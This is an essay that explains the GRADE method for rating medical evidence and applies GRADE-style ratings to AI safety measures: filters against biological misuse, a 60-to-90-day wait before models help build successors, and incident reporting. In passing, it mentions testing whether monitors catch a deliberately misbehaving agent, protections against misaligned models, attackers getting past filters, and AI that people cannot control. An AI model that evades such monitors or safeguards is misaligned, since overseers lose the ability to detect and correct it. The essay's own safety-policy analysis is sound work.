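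Asking experts what their opinion rests on often reveals evidence the panel can rate. *Core GRADE 5* cites a study that found most recommendations labelled "expert opinion" rested on indirect evidence. For example, a panel might say there is no evidence on a drug in children when it is relying on trials in adults. Guyatt and colleagues think even very low certainty evidence is better than none, but they warn against reading too much into it. Early in the pandemic, indirect evidence encouraged doctors to give COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, and their enthusiasm proved misguided.

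GRADE can also rate predictions from mathematical models, which panels use when they can't measure an outcome directly. After a workshop in 2017, Brozek and colleagues concluded that the usual reasons for lowering or raising a rating apply to models too. The panel has to judge the model itself as well as the data and assumptions that go into it.

Suppose officials want to predict how many deaths a vaccine would prevent in an epidemic that hasn't started. Good trials may show how well the vaccine protects each person. But the prediction also depends on how fast the disease spreads, which officials might estimate from a few early cases, and on how people would change their behaviour, which they might have to guess. If those two inputs largely determine the answer, the prediction should get a lower rating than the vaccine trials, however elaborate the equations are.

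Brozek and colleagues suggest building a new model for the situation, adapting the existing model that gives the most certain results, or comparing the results of several models. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't all share the same doubtful assumption. The approach covers quantitative models, so an expert's unexplained hunch isn't covered, though it could be one of a model's inputs. In 2020 the working group was still developing detailed rules for rating models.

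### Good practice statements

When advice is too obvious to be worth rating, a panel can issue it as a good practice statement, which has no certainty rating. GRADE reserves these statements for clear, necessary advice whose benefit plainly outweighs its harm, and for which collecting the indirect evidence would waste the panel's time. A useful test is whether anyone would seriously defend the opposite advice.

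*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) reports that an Irish sepsis guideline included 18 such statements. The advice to discuss surgical risk with patients before a heart valve procedure might also fit this category, since few surgeons would argue for hiding it.

The category is easy to abuse, because people who believe in a treatment tend to think its benefit is obvious. Doctors once compared stents for narrowed kidney arteries to a parachute, meaning that the benefit was too obvious to need a trial, but trials then found no benefit. A good practice statement should therefore explain why it doesn't need testing, so that sceptics can challenge the reasoning.

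### Five reasons to give strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE discourages discordant recommendations, but Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which strong advice on weak evidence may be justified. In all five, the panel would have "a low level of regret" if later evidence proved its advice wrong.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | For the treatment | An antiviral drug for people with avian influenza |
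| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is well established | Against the treatment | Whole-body scans to look for cancer |
| Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and good evidence shows that one is less harmful or costly | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of surgery or radiation for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria |
| Good evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful | Against the option that may be more harmful | Avoiding certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy |
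| Weak evidence suggests that the treatment could cause catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men who have prostate cancer or may have it |

Two of these involve catastrophe, but only one favors treatment. Patients with avian influenza are already in danger, and the drug might remove that danger, whereas the treatment for men with prostate cancer might create danger by making the cancer spread.

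MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, limits the exception for emergencies to treatments whose side effects are not prohibitive and whose cost is small compared with the benefit. The World Health Organization's advice on avian influenza met these conditions. The evidence for it came from a few small groups of patients, early laboratory research and trials in seasonal influenza. But the disease killed many of the people it infected, there was no effective alternative, and treating occasional cases was not expensive.

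The exception for catastrophic harm has become broader. Andrews and colleagues described it for a treatment whose modest benefits are fairly well established. In MAGICapp's version, the evidence of benefit can be of any quality, so a panel could reject a treatment without knowing how much benefit patients would lose. Neither version gives a minimum probability for the catastrophe. A panel that took the wording literally could reject almost anything, because someone can usually imagine a catastrophe. Panels therefore still have to judge whether weak evidence of harm is strong enough to take seriously.

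Trained reviewers can apply the exceptions fairly consistently. In the study by Yao and colleagues, two of the researchers independently judged which discordant recommendations fitted an exception. Their agreement was 0.74 for the cardiology guidelines and 0.81 for the cancer guidelines, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the discordant recommendations did not fit any of the exceptions.

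Panels may also rely on an exception without saying so. In Irish national guidelines, Chong and colleagues found 78 strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence. Just over 70% fitted an exception, usually the one for life-threatening situations, but no guideline mentioned the exceptions. None of the 78 involved potential catastrophic harm. Those that fitted no exception were mostly about procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

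### Whether the ratings predict change

If GRADE works, later studies should change highly rated results less often than poorly rated ones. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using the version of GRADE that American government-funded review centres follow. They took 37 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international network of researchers, and reconstructed the evidence available at earlier dates, which gave them 160 sets of studies. Professional reviewers in Austria, Canada and the United States rated each set, and the researchers checked whether its estimate held up as later studies arrived.

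GRADE's ratings were poor predictors of whether an estimate would stay stable. The researchers measured this with a C-index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen estimate that stayed stable had a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that changed, with ties counting as half. A perfect method would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how the researchers defined "stable", and the highest confidence limit was only 0.67.

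Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86% of highly rated estimates to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did. They had expected at most 33% of estimates with the lowest rating to stay stable, but 54% did, even under the strictest definition of stability. Reviewers agreed only moderately about which rating to give, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

These results may understate how well GRADE's ratings predict change. Only 17 of the 160 sets had a high rating, so one additional stable result would have raised that group's figure by six percentage points. All 37 reviews ended with high-rated evidence, so early results on those questions were probably more reliable than early results in general. That would make the low ratings look stricter than they were. The researchers concluded that many low ratings were too strict. They had little obvious reason to be unfair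 to GRADE, since two of them belonged to the GRADE Working Group and three had helped write the guidance they were testing.

In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2024) compared 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials with later updates of the same reviews. They used the ratings that review authors had already published, and checked whether the main result kept the same direction and statistical significance.

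| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High certainty results were clearly more stable than those with the three lower ratings, 71% of which stayed the same. But the lower ratings were not in the expected order. Very low certainty results were about as stable as moderate ones, and the differences among the three ratings could easily be due to chance. A panel therefore has some reason to trust a "high" rating, but little reason to expect a "moderate" result to last longer than a "very low" one.

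Grouping the results by their number of separate limitations put them in a more sensible order. Of the results with no serious limitation, 93% stayed the same, compared with 75% of those with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. This number can't always be worked out from a GRADE rating, because one very serious limitation lowers the rating as far as two serious ones. Listing the limitations beside the rating may therefore be more useful than giving the rating alone. The evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the average size of the change was no larger with three limitations than with two.

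The updates were also a fairly weak test, because each updated estimate still included the original trials, which limited how far it could move. For a typical high certainty result, the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, fell by only 13%, about what adding a third more data would produce (1 ÷ 0.87² ≈ 1.32). A result could also count as stable if it was inconclusive both before and after the update, which may help explain why very low certainty results did so well.

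A stable result can be wrong. Observational studies of hormone therapy consistently found for years that it protected the heart, because they had the same biases. GRADE would have correctly rated that evidence low, but in a test of stability the low rating would have looked like a mistake until 2002. Neither study compared ratings with the true effects of treatments. Djulbegovic and colleagues looked only at randomised trials, so we can't tell from their results how well GRADE rates models or other evidence that panels use when there are no trials.

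### Whether GRADE restrains experts

A *BMJ* letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* complains that people often use GRADE to make flawed studies look credible instead of examining the trials rigorously. A rating can have this effect because it looks like a measurement. Readers see the word "moderate" but not the arguments about how many flaws make a study biased or how many deaths make a benefit important.

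GRADE's developers acknowledge that its ratings depend on judgment. Guidance from Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* says that ratings reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts", or overall impressions, of the people who make them. The guidance was replying to someone who felt that the evidence deserved less certainty than GRADE seemed to give it, and it said that anyone in that position has misread what GRADE implies. *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations Using Systematic Reviews* also acknowledges that dividing certainty into four levels is partly arbitrary, but argues that simplicity and transparency justify this.

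This is a reasonable answer to the charge of false precision, but if raters may adjust a rating until it matches their impression, GRADE can do little to correct a panel whose impression is wrong. Enthusiasts for a treatment could use the same principle to raise a rating. The fixed starting levels offer some protection, since doctors who were sure about hormone therapy would still have had to start at "low" and give a specific reason for going higher.

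The best defence of GRADE is that it makes experts show their reasoning, so that someone who disagrees can point to the step where they think the panel went wrong. That works only if panels publish their reasoning. Chong and colleagues studied eight Irish guidelines, four of which included the completed form that GRADE provides for this purpose.

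## Rating AI safety recommendations with GRADE

Nobody appears to have published GRADE ratings for individual AI safety measures. Researchers have graded whole safety frameworks and proposed ways to rate how confident auditors are, but a standard-setter also needs to know how likely a particular safeguard is to prevent harm. The illustrative ratings below show how a panel could judge three measures: filters for biological questions, a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, and incident reporting. A real panel would first search for evidence systematically and might rate it differently.

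### What researchers have graded so far

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose grading each company's framework from A to F on seven criteria. One criterion, credibility, is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Graders would look at the evidence behind the company's thresholds, tests and safeguards. But each framework gets only one credibility grade, so the same grade would cover both a well-tested filter and an untested rule about pausing. Alaga and colleagues also acknowledge that graders may score inconsistently, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively.

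Stelling and colleagues looked more closely at the evidence for particular safeguards and gave OpenAI 50% on whether it had shown that its protections against misaligned models were good enough. OpenAI described useful tests, such as training an AI agent to misbehave and checking whether monitors catch it, but only as "potential" ones. The score depends on whether a company describes convincing evidence, not on what its tests found.

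Other proposals rate confidence in a conclusion about a company or a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out "AI Assurance Levels", which state how sure an auditor is about a company's safety practices, and an auditor can be very sure that they are poor. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much doubt remains, to assess the argument that a model is not capable enough to help cyberattackers. These methods can help a regulator decide whether to believe a company, but they don't estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents.

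Ziosi and colleagues order safeguards by the level at which they act, from training data to the wider ecosystem. They follow the engineering principle that safe design works better than protective guards, and guards better than warnings. Their order ranks measures by how effective they ought to be, so a measure near the top may have little evidence behind it.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, comes closer to GRADE because it rates a safeguard separately from the evidence for it. A strong safeguard that appears only in the developer's documentation can get the top rating of 3, but with a low evidence level. A safeguard that the developer offers but has not switched on gets at most 1.

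Researchers have already applied GRADE to machine learning, though not to safety measures. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to match AI requests with suitable models, adapts GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. Claims that one approach performed better than another started at low certainty, and all ended at low or very low. Evidence for safety measures is unlikely to rate higher, since performance is easier to observe than a prevented catastrophe.

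*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects proposed measures from widely discussed documents and sorts them into categories. A panel could start with this list.

### Adapting GRADE to AI

In *What is GRADE?*, the GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches". It expects anyone who claims to use GRADE to work from systematic reviews, rate both benefits and harms, and give reasons for each judgment behind a recommendation. The ratings below aren't based on systematic reviews and change some of GRADE's rules, so it is fairer to call them GRADE-style. An AI panel that makes similar changes should also disclose them.

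Some parts of GRADE apply easily to AI safety. A panel can set a threshold for an important effect and rate its certainty for a filter just as it would for a drug. GRADE also extends beyond clinical care. *Evidence to decision and making recommendations*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), lists versions of GRADE's decision framework for public health and for environmental and occupational health.

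The most important change to GRADE is to publish separate ratings of the evidence that a safeguard works in testing and the evidence that it reduces harm. GRADE normally uses the lowest rating among the critical outcomes as the overall rating. For AI catastrophes, that would almost always be "very low", so readers could not tell a carefully tested filter from an untested one.

The panel also has to judge the type of outcome a study measures separately from how closely the study matches the question. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, makes this distinction. A study can examine exactly the right kind of system but measure only what happens inside the model, while a study of how a whole system behaves can reveal little about the part the panel is asking about.

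A chain of steps usually separates the test from the harm. A filter saves lives only if it blocks dangerous answers, attackers can't get those answers elsewhere, the answers would have helped them, and the attack would otherwise have gone ahead. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, argues that GRADE handles such chains badly because reviewers tend to treat the evidence as indirect and rate it low or very low, even when the evidence for every step is excellent. Norris would rate each step and then the whole chain, and points to the US Preventive Services Task Force, which already assesses linked evidence on medical screening. An AI panel could do the same, and would learn which step most needs research.

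GRADE also needs new starting levels. Testers who send the same requests to a model with its filter on and off are running an experiment, so the evidence can start at high. A forecast from a mathematical model could start at low, because the model's structure and inputs involve many untested choices.

The panel should also rate evidence as indirect when it is applied to new models or new attackers. A filter that stops hobbyists on one model may fail against a skilled team or on the model's successor.

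### Misuse filters for biological questions

The panel first has to specify what it is comparing. Here, it asks whether a developer that hosts a model able to help with biological weapons should add a filter or offer the same model without one. The panel excludes downloadable models because users can remove the filter.

| | Blocks dangerous answers in tests | Prevents deaths | Blocks legitimate research |
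| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Share of dangerous requests that get a useful answer | Deaths from epidemics that people cause with AI's help | Useful work that researchers lose or delay |
| Available evidence | Developers' own attack tests and bounty programmes | Randomised experiments on how much unfiltered models help novices | A comparison of several models on one laboratory question |
| Starting level | High, if testers try the same requests with and without the filter | High | Low |
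| Risk of bias | Down one: developers choose the attacks and control what they publish | Not serious | Not serious enough to change the result |
| Indirectness | Down one: models, filters and attackers have changed | Down two: laboratory and computer tasks stand in for deaths, and novices for determined attackers | Not serious |
| Imprecision | Not serious in a large test | Down one: the laboratory result fits both a small hindrance and a large benefit from AI | Down one: a single question |
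| Certainty | Low | Very low | Very low |

A defensible recommendation is strong and temporary, for developers that cannot rule out that their model would give novices serious help.

In the experiments behind the middle column, AI helped novices much more on a computer than in the laboratory. The rating in the table is not lowered for this inconsistency, because laboratory work takes manual skill, which plausibly explains the difference.

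The table leaves out the experts' forecast about biological safeguards because the forecast covers a package of measures and doesn't show how much of the effect they attributed to filters.

Even a perfect test would leave the number of lives saved uncertain, because that also depends on how much risk AI adds. Suppose a filter removes half of the added risk. If AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major epidemic, the filter lowers that chance by half a point. If AI adds a hundredth of a point, the benefit of the same filter is a hundred times smaller.

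The panel should also rate the filter as the company runs it rather than as designed. No test of a working filter would have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. *AgentStripes* requires a safeguard to be switched on to earn a good rating, and that rule would help here.

A strong recommendation can be challenged because the evidence that filters prevent deaths is so weak. The argument for it is that leaving out an effective filter could lead to many deaths, while a developer can quickly switch off a useless one. This argument holds only if legitimate researchers have another way to get their answers. If filters blocked a large share of vaccine research and vetted access took months, a conditional recommendation would be more reasonable.

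The study most likely to raise the rating is a randomised trial with three groups of novices. One group would use a filtered model, another the same model without its filter, and the third only the internet. As in the earlier laboratory trial, they would practise on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. If 25% succeeded with the unfiltered model and 5% with the filtered one, about 50 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

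The internet-only group matters because a filter can only remove help that the model would have given. If the unfiltered model is no more helpful than the internet, the trial can't show that the filter protects anyone, however many answers it blocks. If the model helps only a little, the trial might need hundreds of people in each group.

A clear result would give fairly direct evidence that the filter reduces novices' success. Laboratory success is still a surrogate for deaths, so the rating for preventing deaths might rise from very low to low, or to moderate if the panel thought the two were closely linked. Independent attack tests on the current model, with results published whatever the outcome, could raise the rating for blocking dangerous answers to moderate.

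### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend this period substantially. The limit is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model immediately speeds up work on its successor until people can no longer follow what is happening.

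Anthropic's own 14-day trial applies after the company trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

| | Delays dangerous capabilities | Reduces harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does a wait of 60 to 90 days delay much more capable AI, compared with no wait? | Does the same wait make a catastrophe less likely? |
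| Outcome | Date at which AI reaches superintelligence or fully automates AI research | Serious harm from AI that people cannot control |
| Available evidence | Two analyses, one of which estimates that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days | No direct evidence. Anthropic fixed many security problems during a different kind of delay |
| Starting level | Low, for a forecasting model | Low |
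| Risk of bias | Down one: both analyses rely on the same forecasting model | Down one: nobody knows what Anthropic would have fixed without the delay |
| Indirectness | Down one: one analysis covers a broader rule than Amodei's | Down two: the delay was to training, and security fixes stand in for harm |
| Imprecision | Down one: the forecasts vary widely | Nobody has an estimate |
| Certainty | Very low | Very low |

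A defensible recommendation is conditional, in favour of trying the wait and measuring what it achieves.

Together, the reasons for lowering the first rating would take it below "very low", the bottom of GRADE's scale. This is one reason to publish the list of limitations. Without it, a forecast with one doubtful input could get the same label as a forecast in which everything is doubtful.

Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay to full automation of AI research is the clearest example of indirectness. It "generously" assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The actual delay would probably be shorter unless companies improve their models mainly in large jumps.

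A simple calculation shows why a 60-day wait need not delay research by 60 days. Suppose a new model would let a company do research *s* times as fast as it can with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the company keeps working with the old model and does work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The delay is therefore

*w* − *w*/*s*, or *w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
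| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 1.8 times as fast | 6 days | 27 days | 40 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

This covers a single new model and leaves out how delays accumulate over several generations, which a full forecast has to include. It also makes the waiting period easier to study, because researchers can measure *s*. METR estimated it at 1.8 for one programming task in a pilot, but the effect on a whole research programme, which also depends on computing power, is probably smaller.

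The rating also depends on the threshold the panel chooses. It is fairly plausible that a wait would cause some delay at any company that follows it, so a panel might rate its certainty in that effect as low instead of very low. But Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for. If only some companies wait, the benefit could be smaller still, because a rival might take the lead.

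A delay reduces harm only if people use the time well. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a six-week delay to training its next model let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests a delay can lead to useful work. But the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

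Before making the wait compulsory, a standard-setter would have to define it more precisely. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one way to do this. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. Sending the fingerprint also fixes when the wait begins, which a company might otherwise choose to suit itself. The required wait might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one version to respond to a specific incident.

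The recommendation could also depend on what the panel compares a waiting period with. A panel that compared it only with doing nothing could recommend it and overlook a better option. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think such caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. These estimates come from the same small circle of forecasters as much of the evidence on waiting periods, so their agreement adds little certainty.

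Two kinds of study could raise the ratings. After each wait, a company could randomly assign research tasks to the new model or the old one and measure how much the new one speeds up people's work. This would replace one of the forecast's assumptions with data. To find out whether extra time improves safety, researchers could plant hidden flaws in test models and randomly give teams of auditors 14, 60 or 90 days to find them. If teams with 60 days found many more serious flaws than teams with 14, the case for Amodei's longer wait would be much stronger. If all the teams found the same flaws in the first week, the remaining days would need some other justification.

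### Incident reporting

Almost everyone in the debate supports some form of incident reporting. Amodei wants the law to make companies publicly disclose serious incidents involving their models. This advice may seem obvious enough for a good practice statement.

Guideline writers have reason to be careful with the label "good practice statement". *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2016) reports that some members of the GRADE Working Group were so worried about misuse that they thought it unwise to issue guidance on such statements. But panels can also go wrong by rating obvious advice. In one study of the Endocrine Society's guidelines, 43 of 121 strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence would have worked better as good practice statements. Their benefits were not really in doubt, but panels had looked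 for direct studies that nobody would bother to run.

Guyatt and colleagues give five questions for a panel to answer. The table applies them to a narrow duty to report serious harm and to a broader scheme for near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not.

| Question | Tell the authorities about serious harm | Share reports of near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the advice clear enough to act on? | Yes, if it names the harms, the authority and the deadline | Only after someone defines a near miss |
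| Is it necessary? | Yes, wherever the law does not already require it | Yes, because existing laws focus on more serious events |
| Is there a large and clear net benefit? | Yes | Probably, but companies might look less hard for problems, and reports could help attackers |
| Would collecting the evidence waste the panel's time? | Yes | No, since other industries have run such schemes for decades |
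| Can the panel write down a clear rationale? | Yes: authorities cannot respond to harm they do not know about | Partly: it is uncertain whether other companies would act on the reports |

The narrow duty passes, since few people would argue that a company should keep quiet when its model has contributed to someone's death. It would probably fit one of the three categories in *GRADE Guidance* (Dewidar, Akl and colleagues, 2026), which cover statements based on ethics and human rights, on essential principles and practices, and on established science.

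Near-miss reporting doesn't pass, so the panel has to rate it.

| Part of the rating | Sharing near misses |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Should frontier developers share reports of near misses with each other, compared with reporting only serious harm? |
| Outcome | Serious incidents involving AI |
| Available evidence | Single cases in which a company fixed a flaw after an incident, and experience in industries such as aviation |
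| Starting level | Low |
| Risk of bias | Down one: the AI cases have no comparison group |
| Indirectness | Down one: aircraft faults differ from AI failures, and a fix is a surrogate for less harm |
| Publication bias | Down one: companies choose which near misses to reveal |
| Certainty | Very low |
| Defensible strength | Conditional, in favour |

A systematic review of reporting schemes in other industries might well raise this rating, so the panel shouldn't skip it. Norris insists that a panel must never turn a recommendation into a good practice statement because its search found little evidence. The panel should choose the type of advice before it searches. Otherwise, it could use the good practice label to keep any measure its members already liked.

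*Good or best practice statements* found that advice qualifying as a good practice statement was common in COVID-19 guidelines, but that the panels had not labelled it or explained why they had not rated it. Guyatt and colleagues would put such statements under their own heading and call them "ungraded". If an AI standard did this, readers could see that the duty to report serious harm is justified as obvious, while the advice on near misses rests on weak evidence.

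Researchers could test near-miss reporting with an experiment. An agency could collect reports of less dangerous flaws, then share a random half with other developers immediately and the rest after three months. Independent testers would check how quickly those developers fixed the same flaws in their own systems. The agency should share dangerous flaws immediately and leave them out of the experiment. If early sharing led to much faster repairs, the panel could be fairly certain that reporting speeds up repairs. It might also raise its rating of the evidence that reporting prevents serious incidents from very low to low certainty.

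### Who should rate, and when a rating should expire

Developers have a financial interest in the ratings, but they also hold much of the evidence. Alaga and colleagues describe three ways to handle this when grading safety frameworks. Outside researchers can fill in a survey. They are highly independent but may be limited to public information. A Delphi study adds a workshop where graders discuss their reasons. Auditors can see confidential documents and interview staff, but they depend on the company for access.

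A standard-setter could combine these by having auditors check the facts inside the company and a panel with no financial ties to any developer rate the evidence. The company could correct factual errors and ask for dangerous details to stay secret, but it could not edit the ratings. If it withheld evidence that the panel considered important, the panel would list the omission among the limitations.

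Fixed rules can also limit bias. *AgentStripes* sets the evidence level by the source of the evidence, with documentation ranked below working code, so the judges do not choose the level themselves. An AI safety panel could similarly decide in advance that a developer's unsupported description of a safeguard never justifies a rating above "very low".

Every rating needs an expiry date and a list of events that would trigger an earlier review. McFarlane and colleagues report that NICE used such a list for its COVID-19 advice and checked ongoing trials every month. Most of NICE's triggers have a natural counterpart in AI.

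| Trigger for reviewing medical advice | Possible trigger for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Someone publishes a directly relevant study | A trial compares filtered and unfiltered models |
| Policy or law changes substantially | A new law requires near-miss reports |
| A manufacturer withdraws a drug, or a regulator issues a safety warning | A developer finds that its filter was not working |
| Data show that the disease has become more or less dangerous | A much more capable model appears, or attackers find a new technique |

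"A new model generation" is too vague to be a trigger, because companies decide what to call their models. The standard could instead name a set of benchmarks and require a review when any model beats the previous best score by a stated amount. Benchmarks measure danger imperfectly, but a false alarm would only lead to an early review.

Six months is a reasonable maximum life for a rating because models and attacks change quickly. An early review could take about a month, as NICE's COVID-19 updates did with help from a standing panel it could convene when needed. An AI panel that had to recruit new members each time would be much slower.

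### Three objections

People who oppose regulation could use low ratings to block it. A lobbyist could quote "very low certainty" from the tables above and leave out the recommendation to use filters. The history of tobacco makes this a realistic worry, and careful wording can't prevent it entirely.

A low rating applies to both sides of a comparison. If a panel has very low certainty that a filter saves lives, it also has very low certainty that removing the filter would cause no extra deaths. The panel should therefore print both statements together. It should also put the recommendation before the rating, since certainty only partly determines what people should do. The hypothetical filter discussed earlier, for example, needed only a 40% chance of working.

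Hiding the rating would probably be worse than publishing it, because an opponent who discovered that a confident recommendation rested on weak evidence could use that to discredit the rest of the standard.

Another objection is that GRADE's exceptions for emergencies and catastrophes would justify any strict rule, because someone can usually imagine a catastrophe. How the exceptions apply also depends on how the panel words its question. If the "treatment" is releasing a model without a filter, the exception for catastrophic harm supports the filter. But if the treatment is the filter, someone who fears that filters would block the research needed to stop the next pandemic could use the same exception against it.

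An AI panel should therefore set conditions that do not depend on the wording. It could require a written account of how the model could lead to the catastrophe, with real evidence for at least one step. It could also require an estimate of the measure's downsides, a reason to think the measure won't make a catastrophe more likely, and an end date. Filters arguably meet these conditions. Experiments show that models help novices with some biology tasks, vetted access can limit the downsides, and developers can remove a filter easily. The estimate of the downsides is the weakest part, so the panel should accept it only for a short period.

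Amodei's waiting period does not yet meet these conditions. Nobody has a good estimate of what it would cost, and it might help less careful rivals catch up, so the recommendation above is conditional even though the feared harm is at least as large. The conditions would be too weak if every measure the panel considered met them.

The third objection is that a single label hides disagreement. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes an example. The tool used a language model to give each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell how it had reached them. The tool's developers concluded that a single rating was "too compressed" and moved to a more explicit method with separate steps.

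In the debate over waiting periods, people could agree on a certainty rating and still disagree about what to do. Lifland thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a full stop both infeasible and undesirable. All three might accept that the evidence on a 60-day wait is of very low certainty, but they disagree about how dangerous the next few years are and what would be lost by delaying.

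A panel can reveal this by publishing separate votes on certainty and strength, with the main reasons on each side. If all nine members voted "very low" on certainty but split five to four on strength, readers would know that more forecasts might not settle the disagreement. The list of limitations also helps, especially since GRADE's lower ratings have poorly predicted which medical results would last. A reader who thinks the panel judged developers' tests too harshly, for instance, can reject that judgment and accept the rest.

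### A strong recommendation with an end date

A standard-setter can tell developers firmly what to do without exaggerating what it knows. For biological filters, it might write the following, in which the votes and dates are invented:

> Developers that host a model should filter out answers that would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, unless tests have shown that the model cannot give such help. They should offer vetted researchers access within five working days. This is a strong recommendation until 30 June 2027. We have low certainty that current filters stop the methods people are likely to use to get past them, and very low certainty that filters prevent deaths or that removing them would be safe. This is because developers ran most of the tests, both models and attackers have changed since, and trials with novices measured laboratory work instead of harm. We still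 strongly recommend filters because a biological attack could kill many people, while a developer can quickly remove a filter that proves useless. Seven of our nine members supported a strong recommendation, and two preferred a conditional one because nobody has measured how much research the filters block. We will complete a review by 31 May 2027, or within 30 days if a model passes the capability scores listed in the annex, a filter fails in use, or a trial compares filtered and unfiltered models.

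The standard also needs a rule for what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the advice lapsed, developers could drop their filters just because the panel was slow. If it stayed in force, a useless precaution could last for years, as gowns and gloves did in some hospitals. A sensible compromise is to make the recommendation conditional from 1 July. Developers could then choose another safeguard if they published their reasons, and the panel would need a new argument to make the recommendation strong again.

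Lawmakers who want to use the standard should write statutes that refer to the panel's current advice instead of copying its text. A copied recommendation would remain law after the panel changed its mind, until the legislature voted to remove it.
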